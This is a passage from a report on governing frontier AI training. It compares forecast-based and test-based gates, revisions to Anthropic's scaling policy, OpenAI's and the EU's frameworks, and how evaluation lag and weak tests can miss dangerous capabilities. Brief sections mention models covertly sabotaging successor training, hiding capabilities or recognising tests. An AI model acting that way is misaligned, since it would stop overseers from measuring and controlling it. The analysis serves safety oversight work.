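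*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit a risk assessment for each one, and eventually need approval. A run should not go ahead if regulators cannot be assured that its risks are low enough. The paper compares this to rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments, which already need approval in advance.

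Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts in which 94 percent somewhat or strongly agreed that leading laboratories should assess risks before training. But a developer can carry out such an assessment and start training regardless of the results.

So far, requiring a training run to pass a forecast before it starts is mainly a proposal. The early policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not treat a forecast alone as a reason to stop, and the European and Californian provisions in METR's survey do not require a run to pass one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for those two sets of rules, applies its risk assessments to models the company has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally.

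The best-known pause so far also began with a test. After evaluating Astra in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused any part of AI development over safety concerns until then.

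OpenAI came closer to a forecast gate with the large reinforcement-learning run that it held back that month. It wanted to do smaller-scale training and testing first, to see how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models would act as intended. A forecast gate likewise requires small experiments before a decision on the large run. However, the hold also followed the Hugging Face breach and the test results for Astra, and OpenAI did not name a predicted capability level that would decide whether the run went ahead. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the run on August 28.

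### What developers could disclose before a run

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate, and to be open about how they did it. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, sets out what they could share before a run:

- when training will begin and end, and how much computation it will use;
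- what data the model will learn from, including any biological sequence data;
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it and how the company protects it;
- who will test the model, and how much time they will have;
- what capability level the company expects, and whether the model will approach a risk threshold.

The last item is the forecast itself, and the others help outsiders judge whether it is plausible. Belfield suggests comparing the forecast with the run's length, computation and dataset size, since scaling laws imply that these should be roughly consistent. If a company planned ten times the computation of its last run on a much larger dataset and predicted no gain in capability, a regulator would have good reason to ask why.

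Early notice would also give government testers time to reserve staff, and security agencies time to help protect the cluster. Once the model exists, outsiders could compare the forecast with the test results and check whether the company had kept its promises about testing.

Companies may object that competitors could work out their costs and release dates from the disclosures, and details of a cluster's security could help an attacker. Belfield would therefore give some of the information only to trusted bodies such as home governments. He thinks the extra work would be small, because a company needs most of this information to plan the run anyway. Disclosure doesn't stop a run, but a series of published forecasts would show how far to trust a company's next one, which a regulator would need to know before making forecasts binding.

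### A forecast gate still needs tests

A forecast gate cannot replace evaluations, because forecasters have to learn from past test results. In the worked example, the scores of 5, 25 and 45 percent came from testing three earlier models. If the testers had measured each score 5 points too low, the prediction for the new model would have been 60 percent instead of 65.

All of these proposals would still include testing. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to evaluate weaker models before a run and then test the new model at regular intervals during training. The dispute is over which result should be able to stop a developer, and when. If an evaluation gate is set at, say, 60 percent and the latest model scores 45, the developer may start the next run, and testers can stop that run only once a checkpoint scores too high. Under a forecast gate, that score and the two earlier ones imply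 that the next model could reach 79 percent, so the developer has to change its plan before training begins.

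## The case against relying on either alone

A developer can use forecasts to decide when to test and what to prepare, then use the test results to decide whether to go ahead with training or release. OpenAI's framework and the European Union's Code of Practice both contain versions of this rule. Anthropic also used one until it concluded that nobody could yet specify the deciding tests in advance. Since February 2026, its policy has relied on written arguments that its models are safe enough.

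### Forecasts that set the date of the next test

The laboratory test from the earlier example shows how a combined rule could work. The capability threshold is 75 percent, and a checkpoint has just scored 60. The fitted line adds 20 points for every fourfold increase in effective compute, or 10 for every doubling. The forecast score is therefore 70 percent after one doubling and 80 percent, past the threshold, after a fourfold increase. The developer schedules the next test after one doubling and tells its security staff to prepare. It keeps training because no checkpoint has yet reached the threshold in a test.

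This makes some forecasting errors less harmful. If the forecast is too high, the developer runs an extra round of tests or finishes its safeguards early, whereas under a forecast gate the same error could block a harmless run. A forecast that is too low is still dangerous. If each doubling actually adds 20 points, the model will already be at 80 percent when the testers evaluate it at 2x. A developer that forecasts hardly any progress could even put off testing altogether. Under a sensible combined rule, a forecast could move a test earlier but never delay it past a fixed limit.

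Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), the company applies the framework to a checkpoint it selects if forecasts and threat analysis suggest that the model could pose a severe risk during development. This matters most for the "Critical" level, which calls for safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI makes the forecasts itself, and they don't stop the training run.

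The EU's Code goes further. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory sorts risks into tiers and estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Measure 1.2 adds the lighter tests at trigger points, which the company can also tie to wider access or new tools. Under Measure 4.2, the company can proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must first act to address them, for example by adding safeguards or withholding the model from the market.

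Under the Code, a prediction alone can oblige a company to act, so Measure 4.2 is close to a forecast gate. But the Code doesn't specify a forecasting method or the probability at which the duty begins. The company judges what is foreseeable, and it can respond by improving its safeguards instead of making the run smaller.

Anthropic's combined rule dates from October 2024, when version 2 of its policy replaced the 6x safety buffer with "informal estimates" of future capabilities and test scores. Anthropic said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. An informal estimate could also account for a new training method, which a fixed multiple cannot. However, outsiders could check whether a 4x interval fits inside a 6x buffer, and they have no comparable way to check an informal estimate.

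### The gap between the warning and the danger

Combining tests with forecasts helps only if they don't fail together, but they share an assumption that could make both fail. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, then researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe this assumption in *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on what must be true for evaluations to keep AI development safe.

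Testers often look for a precursor capability, an easier ability that a model should gain before the dangerous one. For example, diagnosing a failed laboratory protocol might be a precursor to guiding a novice through a whole weapons project. Finding the precursor is useful only if the dangerous capability is far enough away, in time and computation, for people to act on the warning.

Suppose the precursor appears at an effective compute of P and the dangerous capability at 3P. A round of tests just under P finds nothing. With a 4x interval, the next round comes just under 4P, after the model has passed both points. With a 2x interval, the next round comes just under 2P, while the dangerous capability is still a factor of about 1.5 away. If the dangerous capability appeared at 1.5P, the 2x interval would also fail. The developer needs to know roughly how wide the gap is to choose an interval,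 but it can't measure the gap until some model has crossed it.

A rule that combines forecasting with evaluation would miss the danger for the same reason as evaluation alone. Below P, every model scores close to zero on both the precursor and the dangerous task, and a curve fitted to those scores may predict another score close to zero. The developer would then have no reason to run the next test sooner.

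The gap also has to last long enough to put safeguards in place. The 75 days in which the earlier example's model grew from T to 6T would be enough to finish a set of filters, but not to build security that takes years.

Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to state and justify such assumptions. Regulators would halt development if tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if a developer could not adequately justify its assumptions. This closes a loophole in evaluation gates, where a reassuring result from a poor test lets training continue. But Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions well, so the rule, applied strictly, might halt much frontier development before any test had found a danger. Someone who expects little risk would have much less reason to accept it than METR's original proposal.

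### From a trigger to an argument

Asking a developer to justify its assumptions leads toward what engineers call a safety case, an evidence-based written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Test results and forecasts are both evidence in a safety case, but neither is enough on its own to determine whether the system is safe enough.

Anthropic had begun to move this way in version 2. The company had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. Anthropic said that predefined tests could miss emerging risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve in advance. The consequence stayed fixed, though. Anthropic still presented version 2.2 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate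 safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed the consequence too. In the announcement, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" it had not expected when it set its thresholds. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

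The old condition had worked in one respect, since Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out the danger. But it lacked evidence that would persuade other companies or governments to do the same. Any trigger that can be met under uncertainty has this weakness. A company can accept a moderate burden because it cannot rule out a danger, but that uncertainty is a weak argument for asking a whole industry to stop.

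In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic says that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, or say in detail which safeguards will then be enough. It therefore lists broad thresholds and, for each one, describes what a developer should have to argue. The list separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for every frontier developer.

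| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections, or stronger ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security against state-level theft |
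| Could sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | Report on capabilities, behavior, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automates or dramatically speeds up research | Security projects, records of AI development, alignment checks and reports with outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the AI itself |

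These are still capability thresholds, and crossing one still calls for a response. In most cases, though, Anthropic no longer promises to stop if the response in the right-hand column is not ready.

The threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to write a precise condition. In February, Anthropic's working definition was a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. By July, the threshold would be met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if Anthropic observed or expected a doubling in the rate of AI progress that was plausibly due to automation and seemed likely to lead to still faster progress.

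Anthropic gives an example of such a doubling. If computation and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year brings two years' growth:

9 × 9 = 81

Because the condition uses the word "expect", a forecast can meet it before the acceleration happens. Anthropic also clarified in July that the condition would not be met if AI tools were only keeping the overall pace constant while other sources of progress slowed. It acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". These revisions support Anthropic's claim that it can't fix precise triggers years ahead, but they also show the danger of leaving the definition with the developer, who can revise it as its own models approach the threshold.

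### How a test becomes one part of the case

The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, show what this kind of argument looks like. To assess the danger that its models might secretly work against people, Anthropic sets out eight main claims, including these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- The expected harm from known misalignment is low. (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.)
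- Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behavior, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- If some kinds of misalignment did lead toward a catastrophe, other safeguards would probably reduce the harm.

Some claims rest on further claims. For the third item in this list, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, the training the new models received, and an assessment of how those models behave.

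Under an evaluation gate, a missed capability can be enough to let a dangerous model through. A case built on several claims depends less on any one test, provided the claims don't all rest on the same mistake. If a model has better covert abilities than the testers found, that undermines the claim about its abilities, but the evidence about its aims and the monitoring of its work might still hold. The drawback is that no single bad result has to stop the developer, who can put more weight on the other claims and reach the same conclusion as before.

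Alongside the argument, Anthropic lists limitations, including that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. The first is another form of Barnett and Thiergart's worry about the gap. Writing down the assumptions behind a case lets readers challenge them, but the assumptions could still be false.

### When the argument is due

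Version 3 dropped the 4x interval. In version 3.4 it survives only in the history of earlier policies, and Anthropic names no growth in effective compute after which it must test a model again. The fixed schedule now applies to publishing. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and two events call for a separate analysis in between:

- Anthropic publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public.
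- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analyzed. It then has 30 days to publish.

Those 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, which may be some time after the model gains the capability. Each regular report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next may not appear for six months, so the latest full report can be about seven months out of date.

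A report has a narrower required scope than the 2023 protocol. It must cover every model in public use and the riskiest models in internal use. It does not have to cover a model still in training that Anthropic has not deployed internally. Anthropic may well test such a model anyway, but the policy no longer limits how far training may go before it does.

Some conditions for delay remain in an appendix about competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if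 it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument, and its own precautions fall short of theirs.

Both promises rely on forecasts. Anthropic has to judge what it will "imminently" build and what its competitors will "soon" build, often without seeing their models. It concedes that it will frequently lack the information to know whether the conditions apply. A forecast can help trigger a delay under version 3, but only when combined with evidence about other companies that may be very hard to get.

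OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes moving the written argument earlier, by asking for a safety case before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue. Anthropic's reports need not cover this stage. The safety case requires both older methods, evaluation and forecasting, because it has to address the model that the run will produce as well as the latest checkpoint. If that checkpoint scored 60 percent on the laboratory test, the score would support a claim about today's model, but the developer would still need a forecast, with its margin of error, to argue that the model would stay below 75 percent until the next review.

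Whether such a safety case works as a gate depends on who can reject it. A developer that both writes and judges the case has a financial incentive to accept it, because it pays for idle chips while it waits.

### A report without a fixed trigger

Critics of version 3 made the same complaint about Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argued that the company had broken promises people relied on and made future trust and coordination harder, although he thanked it for saying so in advance. In a second post, he read the new policy as a plan of action and found nothing in it that he would call a commitment. Anthropic can change the contents at any time, and the central standard is a "strong argument", so the reader mostly has to trust the company. He also pointed out that Anthropic describes its recommendations to the industry as what it would take to keep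 the world safe, so by its own account, doing less would not be enough.

GovAI was more favorable. Its analysts disliked the change at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company that pauses as promised sends a credible signal of danger, and it attracts scrutiny and perhaps regulators if it breaks the promise. The analysts doubted that a report admitting to a high risk while defending the release would have the same effect. They came to favor the new policy because they valued the reports, especially on models in internal use, and because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

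GovAI also noted that, from version 2 on, the old promise let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. So the choice in 2026 was between a conditional promise that many people had thought was unconditional and a policy that stated the condition openly. GovAI preferred the second, but warned that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

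Outside review does little to change this. Anthropic must obtain a review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers need to assess the risk. In a full review, the reviewers see almost all of the report and can publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Trust must approve it only when the case for release relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous too.

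Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments, led the work on version 3 after joining Anthropic. He answers critics that attaching a severe consequence to a fixed trigger distorts the measurement the trigger depends on. Under version 2, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have needed security that it could not build in time without halting or drastically slowing its work, possibly for years. Staff therefore had a constant reason to argue that the model was below the threshold or that the safeguards met the standard. He thinks a report with no automatic penalty makes it easier to describe the risk honestly.

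He also thinks that ambitious goals change a company's behavior only when people believe they can reach them. The ASL-3 standard led many departments at Anthropic to cooperate on filters against bioweapons advice, which he doubts they would have done otherwise. The higher security standards seemed out of reach, and he found that they distorted planning. Version 3 therefore includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic considers difficult but achievable. Missing these goals would be embarrassing but would not stop training.

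There is some evidence that this works. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to build an internal method for breaking its chemical and biological filters that did at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward program combined. The company set a deadline of January 1, 2027, with only moderate confidence that it would succeed, and reports finishing on October 6, 2026. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal was useful for its own products, so this was an easier test than a goal that conflicts with a release date would be.

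Karnofsky accepts that a company could adopt the same policy and write perfunctory reports, and he considers it an open question whether the Roadmap will put as much pressure on the company as the old promise did. But he rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, because this revision took a year after he first argued for it in February 2025. He could not specify in advance when a pause by one company would do good, because so much depends on the politics of the moment and on how persuasive the evidence is. He thinks such a pause would be right in some future circumstances, and would rather leave the company free to judge them than bind it to a poor rule.

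A year is an obstacle to casual revision, but it did not protect the promise to pause when keeping it was about to become difficult. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels. Readers who had taken the promise as the point of the policy replied that a company is not bound by a condition it can remove when the condition is about to be met.

The argument about distorted measurement is stronger. A developer that measures its own model and suffers the consequences of a bad result will be tempted to bias the measurement. One remedy is to remove those consequences, and another is to give the decision to somebody else. Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. A third party could also enforce a trigger, so the difficulty Karnofsky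 describes is a better argument against self-enforcement than against fixed conditions.

### The first months under the new policy

Anthropic may already have met its threshold for automated research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a secondhand account in Swedish, reports that the company's stock-market filing changed in the autumn from "may imminently meet" to "has met". If so, version 3.4 calls for the measures in Anthropic's own plan, plus an outside review if the company withholds important information from the public report. It requires a pause only if one of the two findings about competitors is also made.

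Anthropic then delayed a training run, though no published trigger required it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on November 30, 2026, the company announced it had moved the early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. It said it would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for AI research.

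This is the kind of delay that supporters of a forecast gate want, because it came before training and the company used it to build security. It is also evidence against the prediction that a company with no fixed trigger will never hold back. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the delay proactive and said no particular safety or security risk had caused it. Outsiders therefore have no condition for judging whether six weeks was enough or predicting whether the company would delay again under more commercial pressure. In the same essay, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei called for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or third parties they license.

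Regulation outside the policy may provide part of the answer. Anthropic has signed the EU's Code and handles its legal duties in a separate compliance document, so Measure 4.2 still applies to it even though version 3 of its policy drops the promise to pause. But the Code lets each company write its own criteria for acceptable risk, which leaves regulators to decide how much discretion to allow.

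## How far capability can move between tests

A developer can stop a training run in time only if test results arrive before the model becomes dangerous. Evaluation lag is the time between when a model gains a capability and when testers report it. It includes the wait for the next round of tests and the time testers need to finish a thorough round. Tests that are too easy or too few to show that the model has crossed a threshold add to the lag, however promptly testers run them. Testing more often shortens the wait but leaves the same staff less time to build and run thorough tests.

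### From three months to six

Anthropic ran into this conflict in the first year of its policy. According to its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company was following its three-month schedule in May 2024, though it finished one round three days late. It also found that standard techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step, might have slightly improved its models' performance in some tests.

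Version 2 of the policy lengthened the calendar interval between evaluations to six months in October 2024. Anthropic explained that frequent rounds had kept it from running thorough ones.

The new version split testing into two steps. A quick preliminary assessment checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to get a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic counted a model as notably more capable if its performance on automated tests in risky fields had improved by at least 4x in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. If either was true, Anthropic aimed to finish the comprehensive tests and decide how to respond to the results within about a month. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it.

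Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, objected that Anthropic promised to make the preliminary check only "routinely". He wanted a commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months, and thought the new rule was weaker than the old one. An Anthropic employee replied in the comments that the policy already contained that commitment, but another reader disagreed. The old rule had implied a deadline for finishing tests, which is awkward when nobody knows how long they will take, and the new one set a date for starting them. Stein-Perlman accepted that Anthropic surely intended no more than six months, but said that loose wording made it harder to say what the company had committed to.

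A deadline for starting an assessment is easier to meet than one for finishing it, but safety depends on when the company gets the result. Suppose a model gains a dangerous capability the day after a comprehensive assessment ends. If the next assessment starts six months later and takes a month, the company learns of the capability after seven months, or later if the routine check is late.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed twelve companies' policies and found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Anthropic did give a plausible reason for this change. But whether six months is short enough depends on how fast models improve, and they have improved faster since 2024.

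### Six months on METR's trend

METR tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate (usually 50 percent). Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Other recent estimates are slower. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's 80 percent horizon at 4.2 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months.

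The growth between two tests is

growth = 2^(interval ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | A 2-hour horizon becomes | Growth in 7 months, with a month of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8x | about 3.6 hours | 2x |
| 4 months | 2.8x | about 5.7 hours | 3.4x |
| 89 days | 4.1x | about 8 hours | 5.3x |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours as an early checkpoint for automated AI research. With a doubling time of 89 days, the frontier could move from the bottom of that range to the top, a fourfold increase, in a single six-month interval. To limit growth between tests to what six months allowed when the doubling time was seven months, a developer would have to test about every three and a half months if the doubling time were four months, or every 76 days if it were 89 days.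 Anthropic's original interval of three months falls between those two and would have been about right.

However, METR's trend runs across successive models from several companies, and many of those models would have triggered Anthropic's 4x rule before six months had passed. But the six-month rule could easily come first, because effective compute grows ninefold in Anthropic's example of a normal year, and at that rate a 4x increase takes about seven and a half months.

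The latest part of the trend is also uncertain. METR's March 2026 correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, so the 89-day doubling time from January may be too short. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had by then reached at least 16 hours. METR's chart therefore cannot show whether the best models' horizons are still doubling every three months, every four, or more slowly.

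### How long the tests themselves take

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop the most capable models. Its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* sorts capability tests by how closely they resemble the danger they assess, and the tests that resemble it most closely take the longest.

| Kind of assessment | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | Compare benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe | Days |
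| Bottleneck | Test for a skill that holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique | A few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if results are worrying |
| Threat simulation | Have novices attempt a safe version of a whole attack, with and without the model | Too demanding to run on every model |

If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, it grows by only about 12 percent during two weeks of testing and about 27 percent during a month, but it doubles during a three-month study. Testing time adds little risk if the developer leaves the model unchanged during the tests. It adds more if training continues or employees are already using the model.

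The Forum suggests running threat simulations periodically to assess the overall risk from AI, and applying the findings to representative models. This saves effort, but the assessment of each new model then relies on an inference from an older one. That inference is a short forecast that gets longer with every release until the next simulation.

### Tests that stop too soon

More frequent testing may not help if the tests are too weak. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this problem mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place all dangers on one scale from 0 to 10. Each stretch of the scale has a detection rate, which is higher where there are more or better tests. The testers' estimate of an AI model's danger is the highest level any test has detected. The paper assumes no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

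If the threshold is at 5 and a model has reached 10, the chance that the testers have missed the crossing is

chance of a miss = e^(−A)

where A adds up the detection rate over the distance from 5 to 10. The paper compares a strong set of tests with one a quarter as sensitive. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 per unit reproduce its results. With the weaker tests, A is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the chance of a miss is about 8 percent.

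Now suppose evaluators run out of money for harder tests, and the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6. For the weaker tests, A falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to about 41 percent. For the strong tests, the chance of a miss is still only about 9 percent, because they would probably catch the crossing between levels 5 and 6. If the threshold lies where the detection rate has dropped, both sets of tests miss it more than 80 percent of the time.

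When danger rises by one unit per time step and testing is equally good along the whole scale, the average delay is 0.5 steps with the strong tests and 1.5 with the weaker ones. With the funding gap, testers using the weaker tests miss far more crossings, yet their average delay falls to 1.27 steps, since it counts only the crossings they eventually detect. A developer that reported only its average delay could therefore make a worse testing program look better.

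Bova and colleagues assume that repeating an old test gives the same result, so only tests at newly reached levels provide information. The interval between rounds therefore does not appear in the formula for a miss, and halving the interval would leave the 41 percent unchanged. The assumption is too strict for real tests, since better prompting or fine-tuning can change the result of an old one. But it explains how a developer could test every month and still fail to notice a crossing.

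The paper recommends dividing a fixed testing budget between harder tests near the threshold and tests near the current frontier. Testers who look only near the threshold don't see models approaching it, so nobody starts on the safeguards. If they look only near the current frontier, they underestimate each new model a little more and have nothing ready when progress speeds up. The paper doesn't give the right split for a real developer, because detection rates are hard to work out from published evaluations.

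### A simulation of detection lag

Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, uses data from METR's 2025 study of long tasks to simulate what happens when the budget for tests falls short. Bova measures difficulty as the base-2 logarithm of the seconds a human needs, so each extra unit doubles the length of the task. A model's success rate falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks get harder, and its time horizon is the task length at which that rate falls to 50 percent. The simulation runs from 2025 to 2030 in three-month steps. It shifts the curve so that the time horizon doubles every seven months, as METR estimated, and keeps the slope fixed at the average for the models METR tested.

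In the same data, it also cost roughly twice as much to have a model attempt tasks that took humans twice as long.

A full evaluation in the simulation includes tasks from those the model completes 90 percent of the time to those it completes 10 percent of the time, spread evenly over the units of difficulty. When the budget is too small, the testers drop the hardest tasks first. Since cost rises in step with task length, Bova's budget formula reduces to

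longest task left = f × longest task + (1 − f) × shortest task

where f is the share of the full cost that the testers can pay. Take a model with a 4-hour horizon whose full evaluation runs from 1-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks.

| Share of full budget | Longest task left | Share of tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 hours | 100% |
| 50% | 8.5 hours | 77% |
| 25% | 4.75 hours | 56% |
| 10% | 2.5 hours | 33% |

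Half the money still covers three quarters of the tasks, because the tasks left out are the most expensive. Those tasks would also best show how far the model has advanced. The full cost doubles whenever the horizon does, so a fixed budget that covers the full cost today will cover half of it after one doubling and a quarter after two.

Bova then simulates many evaluations at each date and compares two ways of turning the results into an estimate. The logistic estimator, which METR uses, fits a curve to the successes and failures and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50 percent. The testers detect a crossing if that length exceeds 2^20 seconds, or about 291 hours. Bova describes this as roughly two weeks, which is right for continuous time, but it is more than seven weeks of work at 40 hours a week.

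The other estimator is a weighted score, meant to resemble the commonly reported share of tasks solved. It multiplies the success rate at each level of difficulty by a weight that rises with difficulty, then adds the results. Bova sets the threshold for this score at about 62.5, the score of a model whose horizon is exactly 2^20 seconds.

The logistic estimator performed well even with large budget cuts, and its detection rate rose steeply around the threshold. The weighted score performed well only with close to a full budget. With a smaller budget, it detected the crossing late, and the deeper the cut, the more likely it was to miss the crossing for the entire period.

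A smaller example shows why. Suppose a test has five levels with weights of 1 to 5, and a model at the threshold succeeds on 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent of them. Its score is

0.9 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.5

If the testers drop the two hardest levels and keep the threshold at 5.5, the same model scores 3.8. The maximum score is now 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so a model reaches the threshold only when it solves nearly everything left. If they drop the three hardest levels, the maximum is 3 and no model can reach the threshold.

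The logistic estimator works without some of the hard tasks because it extrapolates results on them from the shape of the curve. That shape is always right in the simulation because Bova generates the successes and failures from a logistic curve. A real model might do worse on long tasks than its results on short ones imply, or suddenly much better. The simulation is therefore good evidence against a fixed pass mark on a shrinking test, but weaker evidence that fitting a curve would remove the lag in practice. The weighted score is also Bova's own reconstruction of current practice. A developer that dropped its hardest tasks but kept a plain pass mark of, say, 50 percent would make the test easier to pass and trigger the alarm early.

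The dates depend on the seven-month doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in early 2025, and reaching 291 hours takes a little over eight more doublings. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach 291 hours near the end of 2029. That leaves little of the simulated period for a late detection, which may explain some of the cases with no late detection. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach 291 hours in late 2027, and the cost of a full evaluation would also double every four months.

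### Testing more cheaply, more often or closer to the danger

One remedy is to run quick tests continually and save the labor-intensive ones for models that do well on them. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers tracking benchmark scores during training, along with how well the model predicts scientific text, and investigating any sharp departure from the pattern of earlier models. This takes little staff time, so it avoids the conflict that led Anthropic to lengthen its interval. But once every new model scores near the top, the quick tests no longer distinguish between models, and either every model goes on to the labor-intensive tests or the screen stops being useful.

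Another option is to shorten the interval as a model gets closer to the threshold. In the earlier example, the laboratory had to retest a checkpoint at 60 percent after one doubling of effective compute. From 65 percent, a doubling would end on the 75 percent threshold, but an interval of 1.4x would end at about 70. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed for this. If a model was barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were in place.

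*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) proposed making the shorter intervals automatic. The gaps between tests would shrink exponentially after 10²² operations of training, before the new model approached the performance of the last frontier model, and training would stop automatically if a test showed a sudden jump. A developer with a new method or dataset would first train with much less computation than the frontier model used, then pause and measure the improvement. This trial run gives protection at the first use of a new method, where forecasts are weakest. However, Hillebrandt notes that some capabilities emerge late in training, so a small one could look harmless.

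A variable interval between tests still needs a fixed upper limit, in case the tests underestimate the model and the developer leaves the interval too long.

The most direct remedy is a test that comes as close as possible to the danger. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) calls such tests limit evals, meaning the hardest tests of a capability that someone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, the model might guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task that is as difficult as making such a weapon. For hacking, experts like those in a moderately resourced state program could use the model to attempt difficult attacks on organizations that had agreed to take part. Karnofsky cites as a precedent the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design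 a nuclear weapon without classified information.

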